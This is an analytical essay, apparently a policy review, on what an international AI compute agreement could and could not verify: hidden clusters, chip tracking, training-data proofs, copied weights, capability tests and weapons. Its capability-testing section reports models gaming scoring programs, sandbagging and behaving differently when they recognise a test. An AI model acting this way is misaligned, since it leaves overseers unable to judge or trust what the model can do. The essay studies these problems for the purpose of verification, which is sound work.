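Cooling is the main clue in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment normally found on much larger ones. In a US survey that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of cooling towers beside a small building is therefore suspicious. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same chillers as a hotel. A cluster of 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container with air-conditioning units of a kind found on 43% of US commercial buildings.

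Koopmanschap and Barten support this with results from a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The hypothetical cluster of 500 H100s would draw about half a megawatt, as much as each of the two smallest sites.

Four sites are a very small sample, since a program that finds half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Success with the larger sites also doesn't show how many factories and hospitals the program would wrongly flag in a nationwide search. Koopmanschap and Barten list their reliance on this single analysis as a limitation. They say it shows that detection is possible at about 10 MW, but not that smaller sites are undetectable, because intelligence agencies may have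 better methods.

The breaking point also depends on how efficient the chips are, because cooling equipment reveals only how much heat they produce. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of power for its computing equipment, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, work out at about 0.85 kilowatts. At these rates, 10 MW would supply roughly 4,800 H100-equivalents of Huawei's chips but 11,800 of those in Memphis, so a state with the more efficient chips can hide more than twice as much computing power with the same amount of cooling.

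Other methods of detecting a cluster from outside also have limits. A utility would notice a constant load of 10 MW, but the load could come from a cryptocurrency mine. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which draw far more. The Verifier would also need the utility's cooperation, and the owner could avoid the utility by generating power on site. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but the suspected state can close its airspace. Intercepting internet traffic reveals little, because the distinctive exchanges of a training run stay on the cluster's internal network. Vibration and noise sensors have to be near the building, so they are useful mainly for confirming a suspicion.

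All of these sizes assume the owner isn't trying to hide the cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect the larger one to be difficult to conceal. They say the effect of concealment is very uncertain and needs more research.

### What sales and ownership records add

The Verifier can also start from the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and identified facilities housing 15% of the total. The total is in H100-equivalents, which measure computing power rather than the number of individual chips. The 15% appears to be a share of an earlier, smaller total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives 2.5 million out of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents, at 13 large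 US sites.

Coverage has since grown quickly. Epoch AI put it at 26% on 31 March 2026, or 5.2 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that it had reached 44% by 16 September, across 86 sites. A later version of the database lists 96 sites.

This growth mostly reflects how much effort Epoch AI put into the search. Its researchers concentrated on the largest data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that they find sites through company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, as well as satellite images. A government hiding a cluster would presumably not announce it. The 44% therefore measures how much is in the database, not the chance of finding a secret site.

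The ownership figures leave about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, of which 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies as a group and 3.36 million to other owners, many of them ordinary smaller companies. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to reduce the unexplained part to around a million, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

That bound works only if known owners have nothing to hide, which is one of the things the Verifier is trying to find out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates ownership from company disclosures, analysts' reports and news coverage, and does not track how the chips are used. Its figures for China leave out smuggled chips, so some of those chips may be counted under an earlier buyer. A state could also order a well-known company to move some of its chips to a secret site.

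Ownership is at least concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, so a Verifier could cover most of the total by inspecting five companies. The other 29% is about 5.9 million H100-equivalents, enough for nearly 12,000 clusters of 500. One such cluster is about 1/40,000 of the world total, far smaller than the errors in any estimate based on sales figures.

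### Why the required size keeps falling

The estimate that Scher and colleagues use, a threefold improvement in efficiency each year, also reduces the number of chips that a secret project needs. A rate of sixfold, chosen here only to show how much the answer depends on this number, gives very different results for a task that needs 10,000 chips now:

| Yearly improvement | Chips needed after two years | Time until 500 chips are enough | Time until 16 chips are enough |
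|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1,100 | 2.7 years | 5.9 years |
| 6× | 280 | 1.7 years | 3.6 years |

On either assumption, the cluster needed for a given ability shrinks within two years from a size satellites can probably find to one they probably can't. But an average could be misleading, because the computation needed for a particular dangerous ability may fall faster or slower than it does for AI as a whole.

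Better hardware also makes the building smaller. Epoch AI finds that the records for computing capacity and power capacity at a single site double every seven and ten months, respectively. Together these trends suggest that each megawatt supports about 1.4 times as much computation every year. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 4.3 a year, and a task that needs 10 MW now would need about 0.5 MW in two years. This is a rough calculation. In Epoch AI's own simulations, the growth in computing capacity ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

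### Splitting a run between distant sites

A state could also keep each site small by dividing one training run among many sites. The obstacle is communication, because the sites have to keep combining the corrections they calculate for the model's weights. For a model with 30 billion weights of two bytes each, one full exchange is 60 gigabytes, which takes eight minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. The chips would spend about 98% of their time waiting if the sites exchanged everything after each ten-second step, but only about 12% if the sites worked separately for an hour between exchanges. The copies of the model diverge during that hour, however, so engineers have to find ways of combining them without making the model worse.

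There is some evidence that training across several sites can work. Epoch AI notes that developers rarely train on several campuses at once, but that it has been demonstrated below frontier scale. This does not establish Harack and colleagues' assumption for the largest models, let alone show that a state could train across dozens of secret sites. For a low threshold, though, methods that work below the frontier may be enough, because a run of 10^24 FLOP is itself far below the frontier.

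A cheater can also tolerate considerable inefficiency. 500 chips spread across 32 sites would reach 10^24 FLOP in less than four months even at half the normal speed. Splitting the chips this way would still be illegal, because the draft treaty counts networked chips together. Scher and Thiergart add that many existing data centres have enough power to host part of such a run.

But more sites mean more chances of discovery. If the Verifier had an independent 2% chance of finding each of the 32 sites, it would have a 48% chance of finding at least one. Each site also needs equipment, connections and staff, so splitting a cluster does much more to hide it from satellites than from informants.

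### How an agreement could respond

Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory, so that few are left to search for. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking depends much less on cluster size than searching does, because inspectors follow each chip individually. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only one makes the most advanced lithography machines.

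Even if the Verifier tracked every new chip, it would still have to search once for clusters built from the millions already sold. Small losses also matter more when verification must reach smaller clusters. If factories made 10 million chips a year and one in 10,000 disappeared on the way to a monitored site, the 1,000 missing chips would be enough for two clusters of 500 every year. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect secret chip factories to become feasible eventually, though they think these would remain easier to find than the clusters using their chips. They leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis, but verification would have to cover those cards too if it had to reach small enough clusters. Tracking is still probably the best use of resources for a Verifier worried about small clusters, because every year without it adds untracked chips that someone will later have to find.

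The parties could also lower their thresholds as algorithms improve, which is most useful for chips they already know about. Baker and colleagues suggest that on-chip features and network taps might be able to verify even small-scale use of a frontier model, whereas power meters are too imprecise and a small operation has too few employees for personnel-based methods to be reliable. A lower threshold does not make hidden sites easier to detect, and it gives the Verifier many more buildings to consider. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

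Slowing the improvement of algorithms would deal with the cause. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP to train today, and the largest cluster a state can hide has 1,000 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, that cluster performs about 1.3 × 10^25 operations a year. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the cluster could train such a model in a one-year secret run after about four years. At sixfold, that point would come after about two and a half years, and if restrictions on research reduced the rate to 1.5-fold, after nearly eleven. Nobody knows whether restrictions could achieve this. Baker and colleagues mention narrower rules on algorithmic experiments that need a lot of computation. Those would be easier to verify than a ban on ideas, but they would not cover advances that a team could make on a few chips.

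Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can keep a fixed capability out of reach indefinitely. They would use it to ensure that governments understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. They see rules on making and acquiring hardware as a burdensome way to gain more time if the defences aren't ready. Giving governments time to prepare is a more realistic aim for compute verification than a halt lasting decades. Scher and colleagues need the longer halt because they don't expect defences to work against superintelligence, but the chip rules in their treaty could not sustain it without the research restrictions.

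## What none of the schemes can verify

A hidden data centre is hard to find, even though it is a building full of chips. Some other verification targets leave much less evidence. Better tools might let a Verifier check most of what went into a model, but no foreseeable tool would reveal what a private owner does with a stolen copy. With weapons, the larger obstacle is political, because no state would willingly show the evidence to a rival.

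| Target | Schemes that address it most directly | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Research on small clusters | Scher's catalogue | Practically impossible to observe from outside |
| Training data | Reuel and colleagues; Shavit; Harack and colleagues | Immature tools, and no agreed meaning of "improved" data |
| Copied or published weights | Scher and Thiergart; Scher's catalogue | Practically impossible to observe once private copies exist |
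| Model capabilities | Scher and Thiergart; Reuel and colleagues; Baker and colleagues | No test that establishes the most a model can do |
| AI in weapons | Harack and colleagues | Secrecy between rivals, and weak tools |

### Research on a few chips

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans some AI research whatever hardware it runs on, so it matters how much hardware such research needs. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in the main training phase of two prominent open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the computation used to train every model in the original paper. He found that about half of the innovations would still have been allowed under either a cap of eight H100s or a cap on total operations at the level used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

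*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives the halfway point as around 10^21 FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, eight H100s would need

10^21 / (8 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 3.1 × 10^5 seconds, or 3.6 days.

The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which the same eight chips could perform in three and a half hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took hardly any computation, because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently and a short trial is enough to check them. Some of these still need many chips at once. ZeRO, a method of spreading training over a large cluster, took negligible computation but needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

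Scher calls clusters of eight H100s "effectively undetectable" and knows of no mechanism that could reliably find them all. The draft treaty would also allow them, since its limit is sixteen chips. An inspector would have to learn about the research from a member of the team, from its notes or from a publication. Researchers who break the rules out of conviction might publish, though a secret state project presumably would not. The IAEA already searches scientific literature as part of its safeguards work.

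Barnett's figures could be too low, because they leave out failed experiments, later papers that tested an idea at larger scale, and everything that companies kept to themselves. They could also be too high, because researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to economise, and under a cap they could run fewer chips for longer. The requirements are also rising each year, by a factor of about 2.5 for total operations and 2.1 for hardware. If both trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP (the FLOP figure excludes innovations that need hardly any computation). Satellites would probably miss a cluster of that size, but it would be plainly illegal under the draft treaty, and it would have suppliers and staff who might reveal it. However, the trend is based on what researchers used when compute was abundant, and they might manage with much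 less.

Barnett also counts every innovation equally, although some matter far more than others. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure their value by replacing modern techniques in small language models with older ones and recording how much more computation the models then needed to perform equally well. Most techniques made less than a twofold difference, and all of them together made less than a tenfold difference. Yet an earlier estimate had put the total improvement between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold.

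Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of this difference to two changes whose benefit grows with scale. The larger was the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. They estimate a total improvement of 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. The two changes account for 88% of that improvement on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total improvement might have been only 20-fold.

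This is the best argument that small secret teams matter less than they seem to. Most of such a team's discoveries would bring modest gains, and the team might overlook a valuable idea whose advantage appears only in large runs. Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress, but Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow it dramatically.

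Both studies include the Transformer, and its example shows that they conflict less than their conclusions do. Its inventors needed very little computation. In the small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, it was already between 8 and 29 times as efficient as an LSTM, depending on the level of performance. A secret team would have noticed an advantage of that size, even without knowing that it would grow to an estimated 352-fold. A small violator could also manage 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Eight H100s would take about 47 days, and the hidden cluster of 500 considered earlier would take 18 hours.

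The large multiples are extrapolated from scaling experiments in which the biggest Transformer had 29 million weights, so a small error in the slope of the trend would change the result considerably at larger scales. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests that developers may have invented methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. Under a cap, they would have reason to look for methods that suit small clusters, and the record from 2012 to 2023 would be a poor guide to what they might find.

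A cap on compute would therefore probably slow research somewhat, but it would not let a Verifier confirm that no research was happening. The most useful countermeasure is still Scher's review of training code in monitored data centres, which a team can avoid only by using its own chips.

### What a proof of training data proves

Most schemes check training data through a declared training run, and they tend to rely on the protocol in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023). The protocol is meant to let a Verifier confirm which data produced a given set of weights. For it to succeed, the Prover must be unable to find a second dataset that would honestly lead to the same weights, and the Verifier must be able to recognise saved checkpoints that the declared data could not have produced.

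Without the first condition, a developer could commit some very simple frauds, such as declaring that training began at the finished weights and then attaching any dataset to them. Choi and colleagues prevent this by fixing the starting weights and the data order through a random process the developer can't control.

A Verifier could meet the second condition by repeating the whole run, but a government that did this routinely would need as much computation as all AI developers combined. Choi and colleagues instead check whether the model has memorized its most recent training data, a cheaper test that Baker and colleagues later borrowed. The measure is

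memorization = average error on texts kept out of training − error on the text in question.

Suppose the Verifier has some texts that the model never trained on and measures how much the model's memorization of each one rose between two checkpoints. The Verifier then sets a threshold that a tenth of these texts fall below. If the developer had secretly skipped all the texts it declared for that interval, about a tenth of the declared texts would also fall below the threshold. If only 2% of them do, the developer can have skipped at most about 0.02 / 0.1 = 20% of the declared texts.

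In experiments on small language models, the full set of tests caught every attack in the earlier literature and added as little as 1.3% overhead to training. Choi and colleagues don't claim that the tests are provably robust.

The memorization test shows that declared data went into the model. A ban on certain biological sequences requires much harder evidence to provide, that no other data went in. Repeating random stretches of training, as Shavit proposed, helps only a little. If the forbidden data is in one of 1,000 intervals between checkpoints and the Verifier retrains 20 of them, it has a 2% chance of choosing the right one. Even if it does, a few extra examples may alter the weights by less than the ordinary variation between two runs on the same data. Choi and colleagues accept that a Verifier is almost certain to miss a false declaration that differs from the truth in only a few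 data points.

Newer methods only partly close the gap. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a certificate, a chain of records that the developer can add to but not rewrite, which a Verifier can use to check whether a particular sample went into training. The protection is more complete when the Verifier can see the data as well as the finished model, but rival states would rarely allow this without a trusted facility. The Verifier must also know which samples to check. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) finds the same difficulty in domestic regulation. People can test whether a model reveals their personal information, but they can't confirm that the developer never used it, and regulators struggle to verify that a developer had a licence for everything it used.

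These gaps exist mostly because the Verifier lacks tools. For instance, if engineers could make training runs repeat exactly, variation between runs could no longer mask small additions. A Verifier with a larger budget could also repeat more runs.

A deeper problem with a rule against improved data is that the parties would first have to agree on what counts as an improvement. A developer can make a dataset much more useful by choosing better documents from the same public websites, and an inspector could read every document in it and find nothing objectionable. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, while the makers of one newer dataset claimed a tenfold gain. They add that datasets are difficult to compare in general, because a standard measure of a language model's performance depends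 on the text used to calculate it.

Scher suggests regulating things an inspector can check instead of improvement itself. A treaty might limit the share of AI-generated text, specify which models may generate it, or restrict the subjects that the data covers. Baker and colleagues would let the Verifier trace a sample of the data to its origin, such as a known public collection or the program that produced it. Inspectors could probably enforce such rules for large quantities of data, but a developer could comply with all of them and still assemble a better dataset than last year's.

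### Weights that have already been copied

Compute accounting can verify that a training run was legal, but it provides no information about a copy of the model that someone keeps at home. The total FLOP of a training run is fixed when the run ends, however many people later use the model, and running the model takes far less computation. Each token of output requires roughly two operations per weight, so a model with 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10^14 FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens. If training took 10^25 FLOP, one answer takes a fifty-billionth as much. A million answers would take 2 × 10^20 FLOP, well below the draft treaty's 10^22 threshold for monitoring training.

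To enforce a rule that developers may deploy a model only under an approved safety case, the Verifier must know of every copy of the model. One stolen copy would make its records incomplete, so Scher and Thiergart would keep the weights inside a closely watched data centre from the start.

That advice comes too late for models whose weights are already public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that nobody can withdraw every copy of a model once people have downloaded it. The developer also can't make anyone install a correction, whereas a company that runs its own model can correct a flaw for all users at once. The report estimates that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks, and that the gap has narrowed.

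If that lag persists, closely supervising a frontier developer controls a given level of capability for less than a year before anyone can download a comparable model. An agreement could lengthen this period by banning the publication of model weights. Compliance would be easy to check, because anyone can see when a developer releases weights to the public. The obstacle is political, since states and companies have commercial and strategic reasons to release open models. Secret transfers between a developer and a friendly government would be much harder to rule out.

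The available methods provide clues about copies already in circulation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes watermarks in a model's output and fingerprints that link a modified model to its source, and notes that both are harder to maintain when users hold the weights. Developers can also look for patterns of abuse on their own services, assuming that people misuse downloaded models in similar ways, or examine modified versions posted publicly. These methods may show which kinds of misuse are common, but they can't account for every copy.

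Scher discusses a stronger measure, chips that run only models on an approved list. It would work even if a thief had a perfect copy of a model, provided every suitable chip had the restriction and nobody could remove it. Existing hardware meets neither condition. The closest precedent is the technology that film and music companies use against unauthorised copying, which he says has a poor record. Someone would also have to establish that each approved model was incapable of restricted research, which evaluators can't yet do.

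### The most a model can do

Several schemes offer ways to prove that the Verifier tested the right model, but even a perfect proof would not establish what the test result means.

A test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because when a model fails, the evaluators may have asked in the wrong way, withheld a tool it needed or stopped too soon. A test score is therefore a lower bound on a model's capability. Statistics can narrow the uncertainty only under favourable assumptions. If a model fails a dangerous task 3,000 times in a row, the Verifier can be 95% confident that it succeeds less than once in a thousand attempts. A rate just below that would still produce about 1,000 successes in a million attempts, and the estimate assumes that real users would be no more skilful than the testers.

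Cheating can instead inflate a score, for example when a model exploits a flaw in the scoring program rather than doing the task. Suppose a treaty banned models that can complete tasks that would take a skilled person more than 24 hours. If a model passed such tasks only by cheating, its legality would depend on whether the evaluators counted those passes as successes, and few diplomats would think to negotiate that rule. A high score is a reliable lower bound on a model's ability only if the model did the work the test was meant to measure.

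A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Scher cites two developers' own reports of this problem from 2026, including Anthropic's on Claude Mythos Preview. Harack and colleagues list "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its ability, among the open-ended challenges of evaluation. The developer may also be dishonest. Baker and colleagues point out that if inspectors test a company's public product, the company might recognise them by their questions or internet addresses and give them specially prepared answers. Running the test inside a trusted facility would prevent this, but the model could still notice that the questions were unusual.

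Choi and colleagues argue that an auditor who knows the training data can direct the examination much better, for example by looking for hacking skills in a model trained on a lot of text about software flaws. Evaluators can also train the model further on a dangerous task to see whether an ability appears. Both methods raise the lower bound on the model's abilities, but the upper limit remains unknown.

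The parties could still use tests to detect violations, since a model that demonstrates a prohibited ability gives the Verifier evidence of one. But failure to demonstrate the ability does not prove that the model is harmless, so the agreement would also have to rely on other limits, such as how widely the developer may deploy the model.

### Weapons and other mobile devices

Harack and colleagues are optimistic about verification except for AI-enabled weapons, whose verifiability they judge "very limited" today and expect to be little better in five years. Their pessimism concerns detailed rules on the behaviour of devices that are both mobile and used for sensitive purposes, and they give technical and political reasons for it.

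AI in a drone or missile is harder to verify than AI in a data centre, where both sides can inspect a fixed building, seal groups of chips and tap the connections between them. A drone or missile carries its computer away from the monitoring equipment, and any onboard device that kept reporting to a rival might also reveal the weapon's location. Compute accounting doesn't help either, because the computer can be small. Baker and colleagues suggest that agreements could limit military models through rules on training data, for instance data about weapons, but they acknowledge that small-scale AI may often suffice for narrow military tasks.

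Proving compliance requires openness that seems to make a state less safe, a political difficulty that Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security trade-off. To confirm that a missile will not choose its own targets, an inspector would want to examine the software that identifies them. A rival who understood that software might learn how to deceive it. A cryptographic commitment could in principle identify approved software without revealing it. But the inspector would also need to know that the missile was still running that software at launch, perhaps years later, when the two states might be at war.

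States could respond by limiting the weapons themselves, as they have done with nuclear missiles. Inspectors can count launchers without knowing anything about their code. But such a limit applies equally to a missile under human control and to one that selects its own targets, and distinguishing between the two may have been the whole purpose of the agreement. The political objection to inspecting software is much weaker for civilian devices such as driverless cars, because a government can require the manufacturer to show its code to a regulator.

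Harack and colleagues expect regulating weapons to stay politically difficult even with the best-suited verification methods. Better technology would reduce how much a state has to reveal, but it would not give a state at risk of war a reason to let its rival examine its weapons at all.

### When a verifiable rule misses the danger

Every scheme checks compliance with rules about measurable things, such as the FLOP used in a training run or a score on a test. But the parties care about risks, such as a model helping someone make a weapon or escaping human control. Baker and colleagues say that translating these concerns into measurable rules is an unsolved problem, and they leave it outside their scope.

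Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that ideal coordination might restrict dangerous development directly, perhaps by requiring international approval of a safety case. The field's understanding of AI safety was too undeveloped in 2024 for them to work out how to verify such restrictions, so they concentrated on thresholds for training compute as a substitute.

Changes in technique can make compute a poor measure of danger. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models, which spend longer working through a problem before they answer, improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in computation in the main training phase. If a developer trained a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the draft treaty's ban, and had enough left under the limit to teach it to reason in this way, the model could, on that estimate, perform like a conventional model trained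 with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The Verifier would correctly report that the developer had complied. Such a model needs much more computation each time somebody uses it, but a limit on training doesn't restrict that.

Lowering the limit each year to keep up with better algorithms would require the parties to agree in advance on a baseline for measuring improvement, and each would presumably favour the one that suited its own developers. Gundlach and colleagues show that the rate of improvement depends on this baseline. They consider a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use the same efficient design. Compared with LSTMs, the series improves by about 63% a year, but compared with ordinary Transformers, it has a constant twofold advantage and doesn't improve. Over five years, using the first baseline would reduce a limit of 10^24 FLOP to about 9 × 10^22, while using the second would leave it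 unchanged.

A rule may require developers to test every large model for weapons-related abilities, and a verifier may confirm that they ran the agreed test on the agreed model. But full compliance provides little protection if the test contains only textbook questions and the real danger is practical help in a laboratory.

Baker and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds where nobody can target the danger precisely, with regular reviews as understanding improves. They want technical experts, policymakers and the people affected to help set the thresholds. However, conservative thresholds also catch harmless projects, such as a large medical model with no dangerous abilities. Reviews can be contentious, because a state that has built its data centres around the existing threshold will have reason to oppose a lower one. The verification record can't settle that dispute, since it covers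 only compliance with the old threshold.
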